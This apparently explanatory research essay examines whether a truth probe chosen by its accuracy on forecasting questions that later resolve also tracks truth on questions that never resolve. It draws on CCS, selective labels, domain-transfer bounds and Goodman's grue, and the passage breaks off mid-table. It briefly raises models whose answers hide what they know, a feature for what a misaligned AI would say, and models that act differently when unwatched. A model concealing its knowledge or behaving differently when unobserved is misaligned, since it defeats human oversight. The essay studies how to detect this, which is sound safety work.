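# Whether a truth feature chosen on questions that resolve also tracks truth on questions that never do

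## Candidate truth features and how later outcomes can choose among them

A truth probe is a small program that reads a language model's internal computation and estimates whether the statement the model is processing is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's written answers don't reliably reflect the information inside it. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and a model rewarded for answers that look good to people may produce errors that nobody notices. But a model can contain several internal features that all behave as a truth feature would, so researchers have to choose among them.

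In April 2027, anyone will be able to look up whether the Bank of England's base rate was lower at the end of March than at the start of October 2026. Economists can make better or worse arguments about whether British inflation would have peaked at a lower level in 2022 if the Bank had begun raising rates a year earlier, but no event will ever settle that question. If a model contains three truth-like features that give different answers, the outcomes of the interest-rate question and a few hundred like it can show which feature was right. It is much less clear whether those outcomes also show which feature to trust on the inflation question.

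### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model processes text in successive stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a single score. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements whose activations lie further along it score higher.

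Real lists of activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1. The true statement "Cats are mammals" has activations (2, 1) and scores 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, and "Lead is denser than water", also true, has (1, 1) and scores 3. The false statement "Cats are reptiles" has (1, 2) and scores 4, and "Iron is lighter than water", also false, has (−1, 1) and scores −1. The usual measure of such a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn true statement scores above a randomly drawn false one. The probe ranks three of the four true-false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means every false statement scores above every true one, so flipping the sign of the weights makes the ranking perfect.

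The ordinary way to find good weights is to fit them to statements with known answers. That works only where somebody knows the answers.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), pairs each yes-no question with the answer "Yes" in one text and "No" in another. One of the two texts must be true and the other false, though nobody needs to know which. The researchers run the model on both and record its activations at the end of each text. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", which mostly removes the effect of the answer word itself. A linear probe then maps the results to two probabilities, p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No"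 text is true.

Training looks for weights that keep the sum of two penalties small:

- consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²
- confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every answer, so the confidence penalty discourages this. For "Are cats mammals?", the two penalties add up to 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9.

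The resulting probes, trained without labels, were right 71.2% of the time, averaged over ten datasets and five models. This is a modest gain over asking the models directly, which gave 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards one of the answers. Probes fitted to labels reached 83.7%.

Neither penalty depends on which statements are true, so a probe that scores every true statement as false and every false one as true gets the same penalties as one that scores them all correctly. Burns and colleagues described a way to choose between the two without labels, but in their evaluations they took whichever gave the higher accuracy on the test questions. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, pointed out that this step extracts one bit of information from the test labels. The original experiments therefore already used known answers to choose between two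 candidates.

Choosing the sign of a feature is easier than choosing the feature itself, because any feature that reverses when the answer changes from "Yes" to "No" can satisfy both penalties. In a model that learned from human writing, an obvious example is a feature that represents what people would say.

### Burns's proposal: a short list and a few remaining bits

Collin Burns, the first author, recognised this problem and in December 2022 proposed a way around it that rests on four hypotheses. The first is that a model will consistently represent only a few truth-like features, because tracking whether a claim is true or whether people would accept it helps predict text, while tracking what one particular celebrity would think of it rarely does. The second is that researchers can find all of these features, for instance by running CCS repeatedly and requiring each new probe to be uncorrelated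 with the earlier ones. The third is that one of these features is the model's own belief, meaning only whether the input is true according to the model's best information. The fourth is that researchers can, without labels, supply whatever information is still needed to identify that feature.

Choosing from a short list of candidates takes little information. One bit is enough to choose between two candidates, and three bits are enough to choose among eight. Burns expected one to three bits to remain, and thought that even ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, would probably not make much difference. He was more cautious about whether the belief feature exists at all. He guessed that the models of 2022 might not represent anything beyond what a human would call true. He put the chance of a usable truth feature in future models at about 75 to 80%, but most of that probability depended on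 researchers being able to prompt or train the model into having one.

His own suggestion for supplying a bit used the fact that people know less than a very capable model would. Pick questions that only the model can answer. The feature for "what a human would say" should then sit near 50/50, while the feature for the model's belief should be confident. In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that people are often confident and wrong, so a feature imitating them could be confident too. Burns answered that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion. That seems right as far as it goes, but the test rewards confidence, and a feature can be confident about nonsense. CCS also penalises probabilities near 0.5, so a human-like feature fitted to such questions would face pressure to stop looking unsure. (Burns also considered a feature for what a misaligned AI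 system would say, which he expected to be harder to tell apart.)

### Letting outcomes supply the bits

Resolved questions are a more direct source. A commenter on Burns's proposal suggested collecting scientific statements that were still undecided but likely to be settled soon, and using CCS to predict them. With a list of candidates in hand, the procedure would look like this:

1. Fix the candidates, including the sign and threshold of each one.
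2. Collect questions that are still open but will resolve (the selection questions), and record every candidate's answer to each.
3. Wait for the outcomes, and score the recorded answers by accuracy or AUROC.
4. Keep the candidate with the best score and use it on the questions that will never resolve (the target questions).

The answers have to be recorded before the outcome, so that popular opinion can still turn out wrong and neither the model's training text nor a careless experimenter can reveal the outcome. When the answer is already in any encyclopedia, what people would say is usually true, so a feature that tracks what people would say usually scores the same as one that tracks truth.

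Only the questions on which two candidates disagree help show which is better. Suppose candidates A and B answer the same 200 questions and disagree on 40. Both are right on 112 of the other 160. Exactly one is right on each of the 40 disagreements, A on 28 and B on 12, so A's overall accuracy is 70% and B's is 62%. If the two were equally good, A would win 28 or more of the 40 disagreements less than 1% of the time, so this is decent evidence for A.

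The longer the list of candidates, the more likely it is that one of them does well by luck. Among 1,024 candidates whose answers are independent coin flips, about one should get 30 or more of 40 questions right. Using more resolved questions solves this, but requires waiting for them to resolve. A harder problem is that a candidate can be right about every selection question for reasons that do not extend to the target questions.

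### How many candidates are there?

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) argued against the hypothesis of the short list. They proved that a probe for any yes-no feature of the questions can bring the CCS penalties to zero. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to one, so the consistency penalty is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence penalty is also zero. The proof shows that such probes exist in principle, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. The group used experiments to investigate those two questions.

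They worked mainly with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many CCS runs produced a probe that perfectly distinguished "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts. When the prompts instead reported the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tracked her opinion rather than the sentiment of the review.

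Another experiment with Alice matters more for choosing by outcomes. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave Alice's wrong answer about companies while doing well on all the other topics. The researchers had fixed the sign of each probe using only those other topics. In effect, they had run a small selection on one class of questions, and many of the probes that seemed to track truth there failed on another class. Such a probe reads a composite feature that follows truth on some questions and something else on others. Other unsupervised methods mostly got the company texts right in the same setting.

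Farquhar and colleagues replied to Burns that language models can represent many features, and that tracking the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps predict internet text. They also doubted that a list of candidate features would be easy to check, even if someone had one. A capable model might represent a reasoner almost identical to itself but wrong on exactly the point in question, and the limited facts available for checking might not distinguish the two.

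A reply on the forum where Burns published his proposal illustrated how large the number could be. In a simplified version of its example, a model keeps its facts in blocks, such as economics and medicine, with a separate axis for each. A probe can read each block with either sign and still give opposite scores to a statement and its negation. Twenty blocks therefore allow 2²⁰, or over a million, consistent combinations of signs. Resolved questions about economics would fix the sign for the economics block and leave the other nineteen open. Nobody has shown that models store facts this way, and the commenter thought the most extreme version unlikely, but the example shows that "few bits" is an empirical assumption.

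Roger tested the bet by running CCS twenty times, forcing each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, a model specially trained to answer questions, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and later directions were nearly as good. Combinations of good directions were often good too, so Roger concluded that singling one out takes at least 20 bits. Burns responded that the relevant number is how many of these directions give different answers. Many planes can divide two well-separated clouds of points in the same way. Roger also found that removing the single direction that joins the average true statement to the average false one lowered accuracy to about 50%, which favours Burns on this point.

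Burns has the stronger argument here, since nobody needs to choose between probes that always agree. But Roger's datasets consisted of questions with known answers, and probes that agree on those could still disagree on questions about an alternative 2022.

### The state of the evidence in 2026

That debate dates from 2022 and 2023 and is the source of the idea. Later work has mostly suggested that there are more candidates. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that some models have no consistent truth direction, though more capable models show a clearer one. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the direction changes with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. A model with 80 layers and ten plausible prompts therefore yields 800 candidates, even before we consider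 whose opinion they might encode.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried a range of methods, including CCS, on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and found none that worked reliably under realistic difficulties. On statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, nearly every method tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy, even with a prompt about accuracy.

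One family of their methods resembles selection by outcomes. They took 128 or 256 fixed probes, measured the AUROC of each on an easy labelled dataset, and combined the probes with weights that rise steeply with AUROC, so a probe scoring 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one scoring 0.5. Methods of this kind, which combine many probes or mix easy labels with unlabelled data, did better in some tests but only partly repaired the damage.

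### Choosing a probe and training one

Once outcomes are available, an alternative to choosing among the candidates is to fit a new probe to the outcomes. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) calibrates a direction on just fifty labeled question-answer triples, and this direction separates correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.693. Using the same method with resolved forecasts in place of the triples would give a probe trained on events.

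Choosing one of eight fixed candidates takes at most three bits of information from the outcomes, and the winner is a feature that someone found without looking at any outcome. Fitting a new probe to the outcomes sets thousands of weights (4,096 for GPT-J, one of the models in the CCS experiments), so the probe can learn whatever happens to separate "Yes" from "No" among the resolved questions. If dramatic events mostly fail to happen, for example, it can learn to score dramatic statements low. Choosing is less vulnerable to this because it can favour such a pattern only if one of the candidates already follows it. However, choosing still returns a winner when none of the candidates represents truth.

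Suppose candidate A has won by answering 70% of several hundred questions about interest rates, elections and company earnings correctly, with its answers recorded before the events. What can we infer from that 70% about A's answer to the question about inflation in 2022?

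## Which questions resolve and which never do

A question *resolves* if a procedure stated in advance yields an answer by a date stated in advance. The interest-rate question has both a procedure and a date, and the inflation question has neither. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal version of this definition for Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests language models on events from prediction markets. The benchmark breaks each event into yes-no propositions, such as whether a particular team wins the basketball championship, and the event resolves when every proposition has an outcome of 1 or 0.

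The resolution procedure does not always match the question's title. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question from the forecasting site Metaculus on whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030. Under the stored criteria, someone must arrive alive and go outside on the surface, SpaceX must confirm the landing, and an agency such as NASA settles disputes. The criteria also accept a landing on any day up to 31 December 2030. If the first crew landed in June 2030, the question would resolve as yes even though the answer to the title would be no, and a feature that perfectly represented the truth about the title would be marked wrong.

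### Four ways to lack an answer

Some questions are open now but will resolve later. Paleka and colleagues generated one about whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years before 2028. The Australian Bureau of Statistics publishes the growth figures that will settle it.

Other questions have an answer that nobody will ever obtain, because it is too distant or too expensive to get, or because the evidence is gone. Anyone standing on London Bridge at noon on 1 May 1300 could have seen whether it was raining, but unless somebody wrote it down and the note survived, nobody will ever know. Recent facts can be lost too. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), a human checker annulled 3 of 100 forecasting questions for lack of data, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.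 For someone choosing a feature today, a question that resolves in the year 2500 is no more useful than one that never resolves.

The inflation question lacks an answer for a different reason. The answer depends on what would have happened in 2022 if the Bank of England had raised rates at a different time, which nobody can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with the same problem in neurological patients whose recovery nobody observes because of their doctors' treatment decisions. Whether a model would have behaved differently if nobody had been watching is also a counterfactual question.

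Finally, a question may never resolve because there is no agreed fact that would settle it. Two economists could agree about every effect of every policy and still disagree about whether the Bank should have accepted more unemployment in 2022 to bring inflation down faster, because one of them cares more about jobs. They may also disagree about whether either of them is making a factual mistake.

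Theoretical questions fall into more than one class. Physicists might establish the composition of dark matter next year, in three centuries or never. Such a question doesn't resolve in the sense used here until somebody can state a procedure and a date for settling it, even if it eventually gets an answer.

### Two hard cases

Paleka and colleagues include pairs of conditional questions. One is whether the global space industry will earn more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, given that the Democrats win the House of Representatives in the 2026 midterms. The other is the same, except that the condition is that they don't win it. In early October 2026, both are open. Once the House result is known, one condition will be false, and its question will resolve to "None", which counts as neither yes nor no. That question will then be about a course of events that did not happen. So two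 questions with almost the same wording will end up in different classes, but we don't yet know which will go in which.

The other hard case is a question that always gets an answer, even if the answer is false. Another example from the same work is whether Pakistan will report a successful winter harvest of wheat and sugarcane by August 2024. The question resolves as "no" if the available data are insufficient, so a "no" can mean either a poor harvest or missing statistics. It resolves by the definition above, but when the answer came from the default, the truth about the harvest is as impossible to recover as the weather in 1300. Anyone using such questions to compare candidate features should exclude those that resolved by default.

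The harvest question also shows how question writers deal with evaluative words. They replaced "successful" with two thresholds. Average yields satisfy one sentence of the criteria, but another requires production at least 5% above the average, so a harvest 2% above average would pass one test and fail the other.

### What the question sets contain

Choosing among many candidates takes many resolved questions, and researchers now produce them by the thousand from news articles. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, built a set called OpenForesight from 248,321 English-language articles, published between June 2023 and April 2025. A language model wrote about three questions per article. The instructions required that the event had already happened and that the article contained the answer word for word. The answer also had to be at most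 three words long and the only correct one. A second model then checked the questions, and most of them did not survive:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Generate questions from the articles | 744,963 |
| Keep those that meet the rules and that the article settles | 295,274 |
| Keep the best one from each article | 157,260 |
| Remove hints of the answer | 150,500 |
| Remove numeric answers | 62,279 |
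| Keep those resolving after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

Questions most often failed the second step because the article did not unambiguously support the answer. The removal of numeric answers is more surprising, since people tend to think of resolvable questions as being about things that can be counted. Most answers in OpenForesight are names, with people making up nearly 45% of the answers and places another 20%. The questions include which country will host the COP30 climate summit and which US state will be the first to require the Ten Commandments in public classrooms.

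The instructions set short horizons. A question should open a few days before the article appears, or a few weeks before for a longer-term event, and a span of a single day is enough. The instructions also direct the model towards questions beginning with "who", "what", "when" and "where", but don't list "why". A question about what would have happened otherwise would probably not meet the rule that the answer is an event that has already occurred. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that using only news biases the set, and they left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

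Paleka and colleagues set stricter rules about subject matter, telling their question-writing model to avoid religion, politics, gender and subjective terms such as "significant". The model did not follow these rules very closely, since one finished question is about a Hawaiian law on carrying weapons in public. The researchers obtained 221 finished questions from 1,019 articles, then had a model write more by swapping companies, countries or crops, so that a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China became one about Ford in the United States.

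This gave them 4,762 questions, and a model with internet access looked for the answers. They discarded 2,095, either because the model found no answer or because its answer contradicted the original article. Only the 221 questions taken directly from articles could fail by contradiction, so the model found no answer to at least 1,874 questions. That is around 40% of the total, even though every question had a deadline in July or August 2024 and criteria written to give a yes or a no.

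The questions people write for forecasting platforms have their own biases. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that they often follow the interests of competitive forecasters. According to Chandak and colleagues, all the big platforms have too much US political news. Polymarket also leans towards cryptocurrency prices, Metaculus towards technology, Kalshi towards sport and Manifold towards the personal lives of its users. Paleka and colleagues took over 500 resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, of which 242 passed their checks for clarity and coherence. Prophet Arena is larger, with 1,367 resolved events and 72,136 yes-no propositions, but its designers chose events partly for popularity and recurrence, which presumably favours sports fixtures and regular economic statistics.

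So politics is plentiful in some of these sets, but in the form of who will win and not who ought to. Long-term questions are scarce everywhere. Paleka and colleagues made a special long-horizon set of 900 questions, and those resolve by 2028, a little over three years after they wrote them. (How well forecasters do at longer range is a separate matter, with its own evidence.)

### Selective labels

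Outcomes are missing for reasons connected with what the questions are about, so a few hundred resolved questions may not represent the rest as well as they would if outcomes were missing at random. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) illustrated it with bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A program predicts whether a defendant will return for court, but researchers can check the prediction only for defendants whom a judge released. Judges don't release people at random, so a program that looks accurate for released defendants can still be wrong about those who were detained.

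*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects this idea to verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in medicine in 1983. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, results from the tested patients give a misleading estimate of how accurate a diagnosis is for everyone else.

Let Y\* be the true answer to a question, and let D be 1 if the question resolves and 0 if it does not. Researchers see Y\* only when D = 1. If D is related to whether a candidate feature gets Y\* right, the feature's accuracy on questions that resolve will differ from its accuracy on questions that never do.

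Suppose there are 1,000 questions, 600 about events and 400 about causes. Nine in ten of the event questions resolve, but only one in ten of the questions about causes, because now and then somebody runs an experiment. Candidate A is good at events and poor at causes, while candidate B is equally good at both:

| | Questions | Resolved | A is right on | B is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 600 | 540 | 80% | 70% |
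| Causes | 400 | 40 | 40% | 70% |

On the 580 resolved questions, A gets 448 right (77%) and B gets 406 (70%), so the procedure picks A. On the 420 unresolved questions, A gets 192 right (46%) and B gets 294 (70%). Although the scoring was correct, the procedure picked the candidate that does worse on the questions people want to use it for.

A standard correction counts each resolved event question as 1/0.9 questions of its kind and each resolved question about causes as 1/0.1, or ten. With these weights, A scores 480 + 160 = 640 out of 1,000 and B scores 700, so B correctly ranks above A. The correction assumes that, within each kind, whether a question resolves is unrelated to whether the candidates get it right. It also assumes that every question had some chance of resolving, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) emphasises.

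The inflation question had no chance of resolving. If the same were true of all 400 questions about causes, their weight would be one divided by zero, and there would be no resolved examples to weight. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets single estimates by making both assumptions. Without them, researchers can generally establish only a range. In the example, A would be right on 432 of the 540 resolved questions and could be right on anywhere from none to all of the other 460, so its overall accuracy would lie between 43% and 89%. For B the range would be 38% to 84%. These ranges overlap too much to show which candidate is more accurate. Narrowing them requires some assumption about how the candidates behave on questions without outcomes.

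The work on neurological patients instead uses experts' guesses for the outcomes that nobody observed. That is sensible in a hospital, but it is much less helpful for choosing between a feature that represents truth and one that represents what experts would say, because the second would match the guesses by construction.

Whether a question has a known outcome can also depend on its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question about whether something will happen before 2040. If someone can already grade it, the answer must be yes, because a "no" can't be confirmed until 2040. A feature that always answered "yes" would be right on every question with that deadline that had resolved by 2026.

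News articles cause a similar imbalance, since journalists mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues swapped the companies and countries in their questions partly to counteract this. Questions can also skew toward "no". Of the 1,499 questions in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 70.6% resolved as no, so a candidate that gave "no" for every question would have been right that often. AUROC would reveal this problem, because a constant score ranks nothing and gets 0.5, but it would not reveal that a candidate was simply giving dramatic claims low scores.

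### Does every question have a true answer?

Writing Y\* for the answer to an unresolved question assumes that there is one. Few people would object to that assumption for the rain in 1300. Philosophers disagree about whether it holds for the other unresolved questions, and this affects what it could mean for a feature to track truth on them. On resolved questions, tracking truth simply means that the feature scores true answers above false ones.

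Realists hold that a statement, such as a claim that it rained on London Bridge, can be true or false even if nobody could ever find out. On this view, the target questions have answers in the same sense as the selection questions, and the only difficulty is finding evidence. A candidate chosen on interest rates may be right or wrong about how high inflation would have peaked in 2022 if the Bank had begun raising rates a year earlier, even though nobody can check. But a realist about past weather doesn't have to be a realist about everything. The inflation question doesn't specify how fast the Bank would have raised rates, so one might reasonably doubt that it has a single answer.

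The British philosopher Michael Dummett argued that truth should be tied to possible verification. He held that people learn what a statement means by learning what would count as showing it to be true, and that they display their understanding by recognising such evidence. He therefore doubted that anyone grasps a kind of truth that no evidence could reveal. In his 1959 essay "Truth", he imagined a man called Jones who died without ever having been in danger. If nothing Jones did bears on how he would have acted in danger, Dummett saw no reason to insist that either "Jones was brave" or "Jones was not brave" must be true. Realists can answer that people understand new sentences from their parts. Someone who knows what rain, London and dates are understands the sentence about rain in London in 1300 without having any method for checking it.

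Whether these questions resolve depends largely on how broadly one reads "possible". Someone could easily have checked for rain at the time, so the rain question resolves on a broad reading. The inflation question looks more like the one about Jones, although economists have some relevant evidence, such as what happened in countries that raised rates sooner.

Dummett's view is a problem for contrast-consistent search, which assumes that either the "Yes" text or the "No" text is true. Even if neither is true, the confidence penalty pushes the probe to favor one of them.

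Dummett's argument weakens selection by outcomes less than it first appears to. Candidate features are read before the event, when the model cannot know the outcome, so even the best can only follow what the model's information supports. Selecting by outcomes favors features that do this well. Someone who accepts Dummett's argument can still ask whether a feature follows the evidence on the inflation question, without assuming that there is a further fact for it to match. It remains just as uncertain whether a feature that follows the evidence on interest rates also does so on counterfactuals.

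Evaluative claims are a harder case. A. J. Ayer argued in the 1930s that moral statements express feelings rather than state facts, and later expressivists refined the idea. If they are right, the question of whether the Bank should have accepted more unemployment has no Y\*. A feature that gives "yes" a high score on that question would then track somebody's attitudes. Choosing the feature would mean choosing whose attitudes to follow, and accuracy at predicting interest rates is a poor basis for that choice.

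Expressivists can still use the word "true". In Simon Blackburn's version of expressivism, people can say it is true that cruelty is wrong, and in saying so they endorse the claim. Human writing uses "true" for both moral claims and ordinary factual ones, so a model trained on it might represent both uses with one feature. That would be a finding about the model and would not settle whether moral facts exist.

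Moral realists think that evaluative questions have correct answers. For them, the question about unemployment is like the question about rain in 1300. It has an answer that no outcome will reveal, and it makes sense to ask whether a feature gets it right. A feature that is good at working out rain from indirect evidence might well be good at working out interest rates too, since both tasks depend on how the world behaves. But even a model that knew everything about how the world behaves would not obviously be able to work out how many jobs a point of inflation is worth.

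## When accuracy on resolved questions says something about unresolved ones

Researchers can't infer accuracy on unresolved questions from accuracy on resolved ones unless they assume some connection between the two. Machine-learning theorists studied this problem before anyone built truth probes. For example, a company might train a spam filter on its current users' email and then install it for a new user, whose email looks different and hasn't been marked for spam. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the filter's error rate for the new user. Researchers can't measure one of the quantities in that limit without knowing which of the new user's emails are spam, so they have to make an assumption about it.

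### The transfer bound

Treat each candidate feature as a classifier that answers yes or no. Its selection error is the share of selection questions it gets wrong, and its target error is the share of target questions it gets wrong. For every candidate on the list:

target error ≤ selection error + divergence + λ

- The selection error comes from the outcomes.
- The divergence measures how differently the candidates can disagree on the two sets. For any pair of candidates, find the share of selection questions on which they disagree and the share of target questions on which they disagree. The divergence is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair on the list.
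- λ is the lowest combined error of any single candidate. Add each candidate's selection error to its target error, and take the smallest total on the list.

(The full theorem has a further term for the uncertainty in estimating the divergence from a sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

To prove this, let A be the selected candidate and B the one with the lowest combined error. A can be wrong about a target question only if B is wrong about it or the two disagree, so A's target error is at most B's target error plus their rate of disagreement on target questions. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on selection questions plus the divergence. On selection questions, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most A's selection error plus B's. A's target error is therefore at most A's selection error plus the divergence plus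 λ, the sum of B's two errors.

Suppose A is wrong on 10% of selection questions, B is wrong on 12% of them and on 8% of target questions, and the divergence is 5 percentage points. A is then wrong on at most 10 + 5 + (12 + 8) = 35% of target questions. This is a weak guarantee for a candidate that was right on 90% of selection questions, and it depends on B being accurate on both kinds of question.

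Researchers can measure the selection error and the divergence, but not λ, because it includes a target error. λ is small only if a single candidate is right about nearly all the questions in both sets. Ben-David and colleagues expect this to hold in cases like spam, because users mostly agree about what spam is. It is a much bigger assumption for truth features, because a model might encode truth about interest rates differently from truth about counterfactuals. λ can also be large because the list of candidates omits the right feature. In the earlier example with twenty blocks of facts, a probe that reads every block with the correct sign would be right about everything, but a short list could easily leave it out.

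The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a similar condition in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Uniformity, one of their four requirements for calling something inside a language model a belief, means that the same way of reading truth from the activations works in every subject. A direction that has to be flipped when the subject changes fails the requirement. They treat uniformity as a matter of degree and expect real models to fall between the extremes. If a feature on the list is both accurate and highly uniform, λ is small. If there is no such feature, a low selection error gives no reason to expect a low target error.

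### Counting disagreements without answers

Anyone can measure the divergence without knowing any outcomes, by running two candidates on the same questions and counting how often their answers differ. For a short list of candidates, this count is often more useful than the bound.

Suppose candidates A and B disagree on 10 of 200 selection questions, and A is right on 8 of the 10. Both are right on 152 of the other 190 and wrong on 38, so A's selection error is 20% and B's is 23%. If they were equally good, A would be right on at least 8 of the 10 disagreements about 5% of the time, so the outcomes are weak evidence that A is better. Researchers then run both candidates on 1,000 target questions, each with one right answer, yes or no. The candidates disagree on 400 of them.

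On each of those 400 questions, exactly one candidate is wrong. Their errors therefore add up to at least 400, and at least one of them makes 200 or more. If A were still right in four disagreements out of five, it would be wrong on 80 of the 400 and B on 320. But the only evidence for that is ten selection questions, which may have little in common with the 400. If they have nothing in common, A could just as well be wrong on 320.

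The transfer bound doesn't help here. The divergence is 40% − 5% = 35 percentage points, and λ is at least 20% because neither candidate has a selection error below that. The upper bound on A's target error is therefore at least 20 + 35 + 20 = 75%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from tossing a coin.

Now suppose the candidates disagree on only 20 of the 1,000 target questions. Choosing the wrong one then adds at most 20 errors, or 2%, and we know this without knowing any of the answers. It no longer matters much that we chose using ten questions.

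The same count of disagreements can shorten a long list of candidates. Eight candidates form 28 pairs, but candidates that almost always agree with each other on the target questions can be treated as one. For instance, running Roger's twenty CCS directions on target questions would show how many distinct candidates remain. If the target questions form an open-ended class, a random sample of 1,000 estimates the rate of disagreement to within about 3 percentage points.

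Low disagreement limits how much accuracy we can lose by choosing the wrong candidate, but does not show that either candidate is right. A and B could agree on 980 of 1,000 questions about economic history because both follow what most economists would say. If the economists are wrong about 300 of those, so are both candidates, which is why λ can be large even when the divergence is zero.

Researchers can also check a candidate feature for consistency without knowing the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein use the example of whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Nobody knows, but the number must be either even or odd, so a feature that gives both claims a high score is faulty. They add in a footnote that such a claim could also test calibration, since a model has no grounds for confidence in either answer. These checks can eliminate bad candidates, but as with contrast-consistent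 search, many features other than truth are also consistent.

### Composite features

A hypothetical feature T follows the model's best information about what is true, whatever the question. A second feature, C, gives the same answers as T on every question of a kind that resolves, but follows what educated people would say on all other questions. C is a composite feature, like the one CCS often found when Alice was right about every topic except companies.

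T will be wrong about some interest-rate decisions, because the model won't have all the relevant information in advance, and C will be wrong about the same ones. Their records on the selection questions are identical and will remain so however many questions resolve.

By Bayes' rule, we update the odds that the winning candidate is T rather than C by multiplying them by the probability of each outcome if the winner is T, divided by the probability of the same outcome if the winner is C. When A and B disagree about a question, the corresponding ratio differs from 1 and the odds between them change. T and C agree on every selection question, so their ratio is always 1, and odds of 1 to 4 are still 1 to 4 after 200,000 questions resolve. The standard correction for selective labels, which reweights the resolved questions, doesn't help either, because C makes no more errors on those questions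 than T does.

Some composites are quite ordinary, even if C may look contrived. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that anyone testing for truth has to use settled, unambiguous claims. On such claims, being true coincides with being "true and easily verifiable online" and with being true and believed by most Westerners. They would like to test models on "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", but can't measure accuracy on such claims because nobody can mark the answers. They also exclude claims about future events, and waiting for outcomes removes only that exclusion.

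### Grue, and whether composites are less simple

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general form of this difficulty in the 1950s. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some time t, and all of them were green. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t, so all of these emeralds are also grue. The observations seem to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, however many emeralds the gemologist examines before t. But the first new emerald examined after t will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is.

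For truth features, "of a kind that resolves" replaces "examined before t". The gemologist is slightly better off, because t eventually arrives and someone examines the next emerald. The target questions never resolve, so the feature's answers to them are never checked.

Goodman argued that when "green" and "grue" fit the data equally well, we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler hypothesis, because which one looks simpler depends on the language we start with. He defined "bleen" as the reverse of grue, so that a thing is bleen if it is blue and examined before t, or green and not examined before t. Someone whose language starts with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so to that person green is the property with a date in it. The definitions in the two languages are exactly symmetrical, so nothing about the form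 or meaning of the words shows which property is simpler. Goodman's own solution was that we rely on "green" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions, which he called entrenchment.

Goodman's symmetry is less of a problem for truth features than for emeralds, because the features a model computes are facts about the model that researchers can investigate. If a model has one direction for truth and would need additional machinery to detect whether a question resolves, then C is more complicated than T for that model, whatever language we use to describe it. This gives some support to the simplicity reply, which makes a feature like "true until April 2027 and false afterwards" very unlikely.

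But a composite can be very cheap. Suppose a model has one axis for its evidence that a claim is true and another for how widely people accept the claim. On questions that resolve, the model has evidence, and the truth axis reads 1 or −1. On questions that never do, it has none, and the truth axis reads 0. A linear probe with weights 2 and 1 then gives these scores:

| Claim | Truth axis | Opinion axis | Score |
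|---|---|---|---|
| Resolves as true, unpopular | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Resolves as false, popular | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Never resolves, popular | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Never resolves, unpopular | 0 | −1 | −1 |

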